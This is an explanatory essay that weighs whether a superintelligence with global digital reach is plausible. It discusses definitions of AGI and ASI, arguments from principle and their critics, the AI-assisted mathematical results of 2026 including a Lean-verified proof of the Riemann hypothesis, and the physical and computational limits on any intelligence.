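# Superintelligence with global digital reach: is it plausible, and how can claims about future AI be judged?

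## What is claimed when people speak of a superintelligence with global digital reach?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Popular descriptions often add global digital reach, which is the ability to obtain data from connected computers anywhere in the world and to cause effects through them. As of late 2026, nobody has publicly shown a system that meets the definition. Executives at several AI companies say that one is close. Some critics doubt the timing, and others deny that such a system is coming at all.

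### How today's systems work

The leading AI systems of 2026 run on models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model. They feed it text, images and code, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly after each error. In later rounds they reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automated check. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). After training, the developer can run as many copies of the model as the available computers allow.

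A model by itself only turns an input into an output, usually text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run it in a loop in which the model writes an instruction, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. The systems an agent can access therefore depend on its tools and passwords as well as on how capable the model is.

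Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The results are uneven. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, drawing on the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes systems that solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

### Where the picture comes from

The idea is much older than the technology. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good, a British statistician, reasoned that designing machines is itself one of those activities. The ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". People would need to invent only the first such machine, provided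 that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. (Later quotations sometimes drop the proviso.)

Better designs would lead to an explosion only if the designers' ability to find improvements grew at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. Good gives no argument for this assumption in his famous passage and simply calls the explosion unquestionable. He also wrote, in a sentence Vernor Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), that such a machine was more likely than not to appear within the twentieth century.

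In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described three ways an intellect could exceed a human one, which are summarized in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parallel parts. Any company or scientific field is already a collective of this sort, so the definition needs a high bar. Bostrom's, as Leo and Pablo report in *Collective superintelligence*, is performance that vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

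These forms differ even on simple tasks, such as finding a fact on the internet. According to the notes in *Superintelligence 5*, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. For quality, according to the same notes, it is not obvious what multiplying by ten would mean. Bostrom also wrote of the "reach" of each form, by which he meant the range of tasks it can perform. None of his three forms includes reach through computer networks.

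About a decade later the subject moved from philosophy into company announcements. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Meta's chief executive based this view on "glimpses" of Meta's systems improving themselves. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, was more specific in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He described a system without a body that controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It could run as millions of copies, taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of other software might slow it down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his forecast that AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years if the exponential trend continues, "which is not certain".

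Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, hedged little in a long post in November 2026 that declared, "Superintelligence is arriving." *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out his reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Wang argued that these problems demand far more intellectual ability than most engineers and business people need from day to day, so models' inability to do those people's work cannot have been due to a lack of intelligence. In his account, the models lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and practical execution, and two years of progress on those weaknesses made them strong at coding, cybersecurity and agent work. Then an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime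 numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Wang concluded that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps models from far surpassing people in every field. He said they still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", in the wording printed in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

Press accounts in the days after the announcement disagreed about whether the proof had been verified. Common Dreams called it unverified, while The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that it had passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Even if the proof is sound, Wang's conclusion goes well beyond it. Mathematicians can check a proof without physical experiments, but experiments are a large part of the work in biology and materials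 science, and Wang lists experimentation among the things still missing. Wang could be right about intelligence, and the remaining gap could still take many years to close.

American government documents now use the word "superintelligence" in an unrelated sense. In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, printed in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers the same systems that US law already called artificial intelligence, so a federal press release about "SI" is not evidence that anybody has built a superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of confusion with the researchers' term.

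### What counts as AGI and as superintelligence

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give the most workable definitions in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are, although those models lack generality. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in a single domain.

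Genewein and colleagues use a demanding comparison group to define "superhuman". It consists of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have to do better in one year than people do in 200,000 person-years of work. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, and then no machine could ever count as better than people.

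They also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent only if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this test, partly because it can lead people to conclude that humans would be obsolete, even though somebody would still have to use the system to produce things people find worthwhile.

Public statements usually use a different standard. Zuckerberg's definition, quoted by Outlook India, is AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", which leaves unclear whose intelligence it must surpass. Wang speaks of outperforming "the best humans", which is much easier than outperforming an entire research field for a decade. He also describes a system 1,000 times smarter than humans, but gives no unit for that figure. Outlook India notes that there is no universally agreed technical threshold, so people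 can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues add that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Physical law and the theory of computation would still limit it, and they do not assume it could cure ageing or restore the climate. Their definition also leaves out the interfaces through which AI would act on the world, though they expect these to matter greatly.

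### Four claims in one picture

Superintelligence and global digital reach are separate properties. A machine could meet the DeepMind definition inside a sealed building with no network connection, and a computer worm with virtually no intelligence can spread to machines on every continent within hours. The idea of a superintelligence with global digital reach therefore combines at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Each claim has a strong version, which takes the words literally, and a weak version, which takes them modestly.

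| Claim | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | It beats all humans, alone or together, at every task | It outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks |
| Data access | It has all the world's data | It can draw on far more data than any person could read |
| Reach of action | It can act through any device anywhere | It can act through a great many connected computers in many countries |
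| Speed | It acts everywhere instantly | It acts on many digital systems within seconds |

Even the weak versions are ambitious. The weak claim about ability is the full DeepMind definition, which no public system meets. But a single counterexample, such as one computer with no network connection, can refute a strong version without refuting the weak one. Arguments about future AI often switch between the two. A critic may show that no machine could hold all data and conclude that the whole idea is refuted. An enthusiast may show that agents can work on thousands of servers and then speak as if they could work on all of them.

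Amodei's description falls mostly in the right-hand column. He describes a large but finite number of copies, states a range of speeds, and acknowledges that the outside world may be slow. Much of what Wang lists as missing, and treats as what remains after the problem of intelligence is solved, belongs to the other three claims. Much domain know-how is data that a model does not have, "plumbing" is largely a matter of connections to other systems, and experiments take time.

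A bundle of claims is also less likely to be true than any one of its parts, so someone confident in one impressive ability should be less confident in the whole picture. If, for illustration, each of the four weak claims has a 70 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent. In reality the claims support one another, since a system that is good at finding security flaws could widen its own access, so on those inputs the chance lies somewhere between 24 and 70 per cent.

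### Possible, feasible, expected, and by when

People who argue about superintelligence are often answering different questions. One is whether logic and physics permit such a system. Another is whether engineers could build it with the materials, energy and money available to them. A third is whether anyone will build it, which depends on choices, laws and markets as much as on technology. A fourth is when it would be built.

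If the answer to an earlier question is no, so are the answers to the later ones, but a later "no" leaves the earlier questions open. Supersonic passenger flight is physically possible and engineers achieved it, but airlines gave it up in 2003. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century failed, which counts against his sense of timing but has little bearing on whether such a machine is possible.

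The statements of 2026 can be sorted the same way. Amodei's condition, "if the exponential continues", which Axios quotes, concerns the date and, to some extent, feasibility. Wang's headline reads as a forecast, but in a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", which concerns whether people will build it. The bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, which Common Dreams describes, also concerns that question, and it would make little sense if its sponsors thought superintelligence impossible. In the same article, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". She could mean that it is impossible, beyond current engineering, or merely far off, and different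 evidence would count against each claim.

### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) attributes three beliefs to what he calls the superintelligence perspective. The first is that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically. The second is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams points out that each belief combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go, and that a person can accept the first view and reject the second.

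Williams is sceptical about speed and scale. He suspects that self-improvement will be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. But he knows of no conclusive argument for this, and he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't count against the direction of change. The developments he cites from 2026 include the Riemann proof, which he describes as independently verified, and thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities that AI systems found.

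Predicting the right direction can be easy. "Machines will become more capable" would have come true under almost any course of events since 1965. Such a prediction deserves more credit when informed people predicted the opposite. Williams gives examples of critics who said that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was about to "hit a wall", or who named things AI could not do that it does now. Good deserves some of the same credit because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", a fair description of the networks inside current models, but he was wrong by decades about when it would arrive.

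## Can a machine become generally more capable than groups of human experts?

People defend the claim about general ability with an argument from principle and with the record of what AI systems did in 2026. The argument concerns whether a machine generally more capable than groups of human experts is possible at all, and it doesn't depend on what AI companies do. The record bears on whether present methods are leading to one.

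### The argument from principle

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts, and can learn law, plumbing and chess. This supports the first premise, that matter arranged in the right way can produce general ability.

The second premise is that nothing known ties this ability to living tissue. If a brain's abilities come from how it processes information, any device that processed information the same way would have them too. Genewein and colleagues rely on a widely accepted conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. They note that not everyone accepts it. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. If he is right and general ability depends on that physics, the second premise fails.

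The third premise is that human brains fall short of the physical optimum. They evolved under constraints that do not apply to a data centre, such as having to fit through a birth canal, run on food and grow from genes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor completes about two billion cycles. This comparison overstates the microprocessor's advantage, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. Brains also use very little energy, and Genewein and colleagues concede that analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. But the premise only requires that some possible machine does cognitive work better, even if it uses far more energy.

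The fourth premise is that engineers can copy, speed up and pool digital minds, which extends the argument from one person to a group. Suppose a program is as good as one human expert. If 20,000 copies each run at ten times human speed, they do as much work in one year as 20,000 human experts do in ten. The DeepMind report's comparison group is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. On this arithmetic, getting from one artificial expert to a superintelligence is mostly a matter of adding hardware.

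The arithmetic assumes that the work can be divided among the copies, that the copies do not all make the same mistakes, and that none of them has to wait for a slow experiment. Pure mathematics comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but drug development does not, because adding copies does not make patients respond to a drug any faster.

### The advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. The first is the speed of input and output. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds. The second is internal processing speed. More hardware can make each chain of reasoning run faster or let many chains run in parallel. The returns may diminish, but people have no comparable option.

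The third advantage is memory. A model's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems have already memorized large parts of the internet. The fourth is substrate independence, which means that a program can move to a faster or cheaper computer, perhaps while running. The fifth is lossless replication. An operator can copy a system and everything it has learned, whereas training a second surgeon takes a decade or more.

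The sixth is sharing experience. Copies of the same model can exchange recordings of what they did, or even the numerical adjustments they made while learning, so that what one copy learns can reach all the others. But for tasks that involve making decisions, another copy's record may not be enough to learn from, because it does not show what would have happened after a different choice.

These advantages in capacity need not lead to understanding. The report cites Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has been good for people. Because they can say and hear far less than they can think, they have to form compact models of the world and of one another. A machine with fast connections is under less pressure to do this. Training on human writing seems to give AI models many human abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

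### A mathematical ideal of intelligence

To speak of a machine as "generally more capable" one needs some way to add up performance on very different tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the DeepMind report's authors, proposed one in 2007. Their measure scores an agent π as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ, including its rewards, that a computer program could generate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit description has a weight of 1/32,768, about a thousand times less.

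AIXI is an imaginary agent that starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and treats simpler ones as more probable. After each observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. It then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward across the remaining hypotheses. It explores when exploring is likely to increase later reward and stops when it has learned enough. AIXI gets the highest possible score only on average across all the hypotheses, weighted by their starting probabilities, so a specialized program can still beat it at a particular task.

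Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out the shortest description of every environment and the list of hypotheses is infinite. An approximation that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011 learned small games, including a simplified Pac-Man. But Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains in intelligence.

The theory shows that "more intelligent" can have a precise meaning by which humans are not at the top. People would do badly in many simple environments, such as one that rewards recalling a thousand digits. But the theory does not show that a physically possible machine could far outperform people on the tasks they care about. Those tasks are complicated, so each has a tiny weight in the total score, and two agents with almost equal scores could differ greatly at surgery or diplomacy. The weights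 also depend on the programming language used to measure a task's complexity. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfortunate choice of language can produce almost any ranking of agents.

Training a model to predict internet text resembles the first half of AIXI's recipe, finding compact explanations for a very wide range of data. Developers now add some of the second half, planning, with tools and extra computation when the model is used. Genewein and colleagues take this as some reason to think that current methods could reach superintelligence without a fundamental obstacle, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

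### Objections to the premises

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. He described it as a collection of abilities that different minds have in different proportions. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human can match. Kelly therefore considered the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. This is a fair criticism of claims about a system 1,000 times smarter than people, and of treating the Legg-Hutter score as definitive. It doesn't apply to the DeepMind definition, which compares machines and humans one task at a time. A decathlete can beat an amateur in all ten events even though athleticism isn't a single quantity. Kelly also argued that engineering involves trade-offs, so no mind can be excellent at everything. That may well be true of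 a single design with fixed resources, but a machine can use specialized programs, as a company uses specialized staff.

François Chollet, a software engineer who later created the ARC series of AI benchmarks, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a mind works only together with a body, an environment and a culture, so ability does not reside in the brain alone. A human who grows up without other people does not develop normal human abilities, and most people with extremely high IQ scores never solve an extraordinary problem. On his account, most of what people can do comes from a civilization that has stored its methods in books, tools and institutions.

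The DeepMind definition reflects much of this, since it has to fix the human experts' technology at the level of 2010. But Chollet's point applies less to present systems than to the isolated machine he had in mind, because developers train models on a large part of what civilization has written down and then connect them to its software. Brains also matter within a given culture, since a chimpanzee raised in a human family never learns algebra. Still, a machine would need access to laboratories, customers and colleagues to do much of what expert groups do, and this access may be the slow part.

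Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that cognition can be separated from the rest of a living creature. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), her paper on four common fallacies about AI, includes among them the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She argues that human thought may depend so closely on bodies, emotions and social life that a "pure" intelligence without them makes no sense. If she is right, the second premise is still literally true, because an artificial body is also physically possible, but a general machine becomes much harder to build. Her view also implies that systems without bodies should do poorly at social tasks. The persuasion experiments described below are evidence against this, at least for conversation.

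Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, accepts that machines will eventually surpass people, but he calls large language models "not a viable path" (quoted in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, *Alliancy*, September 2026). He argues that text carries only a small part of what an infant learns from watching and touching things, and that a capable machine would have to learn a model of the physical world and use it to plan. Genewein and colleagues report that today's models have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, which fits his argument. However, the leading systems no longer just predict text, because developers also reward them for correct results and connect them to tools. A failure of text prediction alone would therefore not settle whether these systems will surpass people.

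Newport (2026), a computer scientist and author, went further than LeCun in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He wrote in September that nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines or knows whether they are possible. He added that they are "many, many key technical innovations away", that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough, and that the companies use self-improving AI to avoid technical details.

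He is right that nobody has published a recipe, and the DeepMind report's list of open questions supports this. But his claims are in tension, because someone with no idea how to build a thing is poorly placed to know whether many innovations are missing, or one, or none. People have also built useful machines before they understood them, as they did with steam engines before thermodynamics. On whether superintelligence is possible, he doesn't say which premise of the argument from principle he would reject.

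### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

The critics' arguments do little to rule out a machine becoming generally more capable than groups of human experts, but they leave doubt about how that would happen, so the performance of actual systems matters. These systems have achieved their best results in mathematics.

FrontierMath is a collection of math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains problems at the level of current research. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in 2025, the leading models solved only a small share of its problems.

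By the summer of 2026, AI systems were helping to settle questions that nobody had been able to answer, unlike benchmark problems, whose answers are already known. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. A colleague had suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

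The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions can break down. In September OpenAI announced that its internal model had shown they can. Scientific American reported this as the second Millennium problem ever solved. OpenAI's result concerned a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still counted only one Millennium problem as solved.

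According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. How much humans contributed is disputed. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described related results that he and Alpöge had obtained. Their work built on a research programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after it learned of their method, and OpenAI denied the allegations. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

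**The Riemann hypothesis.** On the same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. On verification, where early press accounts conflicted, the primary record is clear. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, certifies the proof and gives four grounds:

- Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
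- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the work at the University of Waterloo. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. His check also covers the same hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. A few hours before the certification, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had objected that no mathematician could confirm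 the proof "with full certainty". After the four checks, the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs shared a flaw. Mathematicians routinely accept a greater risk of error in long proofs refereed by people.

None of these checks shows who did what, and the main evidence for that is Alpöge's own four-page note. According to the Hindustan Times's summary of the note, he chose to start from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations and Claude determined how many the argument needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps, writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end, and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI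 solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

No source gives a percentage, and it is hard to see how one could. The note's author works for the company that sells Claude, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that the company went public that same week. On the other hand, mathematicians seldom give away credit for the most famous result in their field. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, calls Alpöge perhaps the best person anywhere at getting new theorems out of AI. He cannot say how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more compute, but he supposes it is some of both.

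An earlier attempt, in August, offers a rough comparison. Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis with very little human help. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies check its approaches, while the staff mostly told it to keep going. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a new partial result about the points the hypothesis concerns, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said at the time that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis. Three months later a proof existed. Alpöge's direction may have made the difference, but he was also using an unreleased version of Claude, so the comparison cannot separate his contribution from that of the better model.

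By the DeepMind standard, this is remarkable but limited evidence. On one problem, a person and a machine did in weeks what a research field had not managed in 167 years. A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, might have narrowed that contrast, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that by Masullo's own account it is far from ready. Luck in the choice of problem is a weaker explanation here than elsewhere. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, as saying that AI might earlier have been solving famous problems that happened to suit it, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. Still, a superintelligence would have to do such things reliably, without a human partner like Alpöge, and in fields other than mathematics.

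Some deny that the result even counts as mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something people can share and follow and that gives them insight, and they find none of this in the AI proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Rubinstein's attempt at a readable account had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. These systems seem to be weak at exposition more generally. In August Alpöge announced a result in geometry with a nearly 100-page paper written using Claude, and a Stanford topologist described the paper to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written".

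Despite this objection, the result is still an achievement, because generations of experts had failed to find out whether the hypothesis is true. But the objection shows that mathematics involves several tasks. AI has become extraordinarily good at establishing that a statement is true, while it lags at explaining why. An AI that surpassed experts at "virtually all tasks" would have to be better at both.

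### Results outside mathematics

Results are similarly strong in coding, where a computer can also check the work. The DeepMind report mentions an AI-run conversion of the 500,000-line program Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

More surprisingly, AI now does well at persuasion, which has no automatic check. In several controlled experiments, language models changed people's minds in short written conversations about as well as human persuaders, or better. This is the best evidence so far that AI's ability extends to social skill, but persuading someone within a conversation is easier than earning a colleague's trust over years or leading an organization.

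Research with no agreed endpoint is harder to assess, because no program can check whether a question was worth asking. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that run tournaments among hypotheses to find new uses for existing drugs. Only experiments on cells, animals and patients can establish whether the winning hypotheses are any good.

AI is further behind in physical work, and most of the evidence about general ability does not cover it. Newport points to driverless cars in crowded city streets as one of AI's real successes, but adds that such systems have very little to do with language models. The system that proves theorems is therefore a separate product from the one that drives, and neither can do the other's job. The DeepMind report excludes general robotics from its scope. That would fit a definition of superintelligence limited to cognitive tasks, but the report's own definition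 covers "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest", which include a good deal of manual work.

### Why ability is uneven, and whether the gaps are closing

Researchers call this pattern jagged because the systems perform far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that look easier. Much of this unevenness comes from how developers train the systems. For a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a computer can check quickly, a developer can have a model make millions of attempts, use a program to mark them, and strengthen whatever worked. Lean is close to an ideal marker because it applies the same standard to every proof, and a persuasive but invalid argument doesn't pass. Judging a research plan or a business strategy takes an expert's time or several years of waiting for results. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything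 you can definitely test". If he is right, those methods would improve AI less at tasks that are hard to test.

Data is another cause. The internet holds enormous amounts of code and mathematics, but almost nothing about how a nurse notices that a patient is getting worse. The shortage is worse for robots, because practice in the real world is slow and breaks equipment, and simulations are only partly accurate.

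A third cause is the comparison with people. Seeing, grasping and walking evolved over hundreds of millions of years and feel effortless, whereas humans have done formal mathematics for only a few thousand years and find it hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation in the 1980s, and Mitchell lists as a fallacy the assumption that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Yates (2026) may be right to say, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, that AI has now overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental endeavour, but a machine that can do what people find hardest may still fail at tasks they find easy. Understanding AI describes a hypothetical world in which models solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

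Some gaps have closed quickly. In 2025 the leading models failed at most of the Tier 4 problems, and in November 2026 one of their successors helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But computers can check mathematics, so this progress is weak evidence about work that they can't check. The persuasion experiments concern such work, but they cover a single skill in short conversations. The leading systems could also improve at everything and remain just as uneven, if their strongest abilities grow as fast as their weakest.

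Uneven abilities matter less for many practical purposes, such as finding flaws in software, because a system needs to excel at only one thing. A superintelligence has to beat expert groups at virtually everything, so when a system meets that definition depends on the abilities that improve most slowly. Researchers have the fewest good tests for these abilities.

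## What would stay impossible or unpredictable for any intelligence?

Even a system with no weak abilities would face limits. Genewein and colleagues list limits from physics, logic, the difficulty of problems and imperfect observation. A limit matters less the further it is beyond anything people want to do. The physical limits on computing are enormously far beyond today's chips, but weather forecasters may already be more than halfway to the limit of what they can predict.

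### Energy, speed and memory

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The minimum exists because the basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. So when a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever its old value, the information about that value passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

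Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), switching one logic gate takes between 10^−16 and 10^−13 joules, or roughly 35,000 to 35 million times that minimum. Fetching one bit from memory takes more than a billion times the minimum. A 16-bit arithmetic operation uses about 50 million times the minimum, though the real gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits.

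Landauer's minimum applies only when a computation loses information. An AND gate loses some because three different pairs of inputs produce the output 0, while a NOT gate loses none because its input can be worked out from its output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps, which lose no information, so in principle computing requires no minimum amount of energy. In practice, machines make errors, and correcting them means discarding bits, which does require energy. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that chips improving at their historical rate would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years unless engineers moved to reversible designs.

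Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the limits that physics alone would place on an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Using all the energy in the laptop's mass, mc², gives a limit of about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The number of distinguishable states the laptop can have limits its memory to about 2 × 10^31 bits. Dividing the same energy among more processors does not raise the total speed, because each one slows down in proportion.

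Nobody is likely to build this machine. Its matter would have to turn into radiation at more than 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about as much power as the sun puts out. Lloyd's more modest version stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and performs about 10^40 operations a second. A leading AI chip performs around 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. Even counting each of those as 10,000 elementary operations, the modest version is at least 10^20 times faster. Cost, heat and manufacturing will restrict AI long before these limits do.

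But finite memory does prevent any system from knowing everything about the world. A computer is part of the world, so it has fewer possible states than the whole world and cannot hold a different record for every state the world might be in. Any system has to leave out nearly everything and work with summaries, as people do.

### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write another program, D, that runs H to predict whether D itself will stop. D then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. In a related result from 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms covers arithmetic and a program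 could list its axioms, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within the system.

Ganguly (2025) points out in *Dual Computational Horizons* that more compute does not help with either problem. Both theorems are about a single method that works in every case, but programmers often prove that a particular program stops or behaves correctly. For example, two of the proof checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof. Human mathematicians have no known way around Turing's and Gödel's results either, so these theorems are no reason to expect machines to stay below human level.

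Ganguly goes further and argues that no AI agent can calculate, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict, but he only sketches a proof. Even if he is right, this would matter little in practice, because a forecaster can estimate how far ahead its forecasts are useful by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

A program can solve other problems in principle, but the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a problem of size n needs 2^n steps, a chip that performs 10^16 steps a second could solve one of size 78 in a year. In the same time, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could solve one of size 157, and his ultimate laptop one of size 193. The laptop is more than 10^34 times as fast as the chip, but the largest problem it could solve is only about two and a half times as large.

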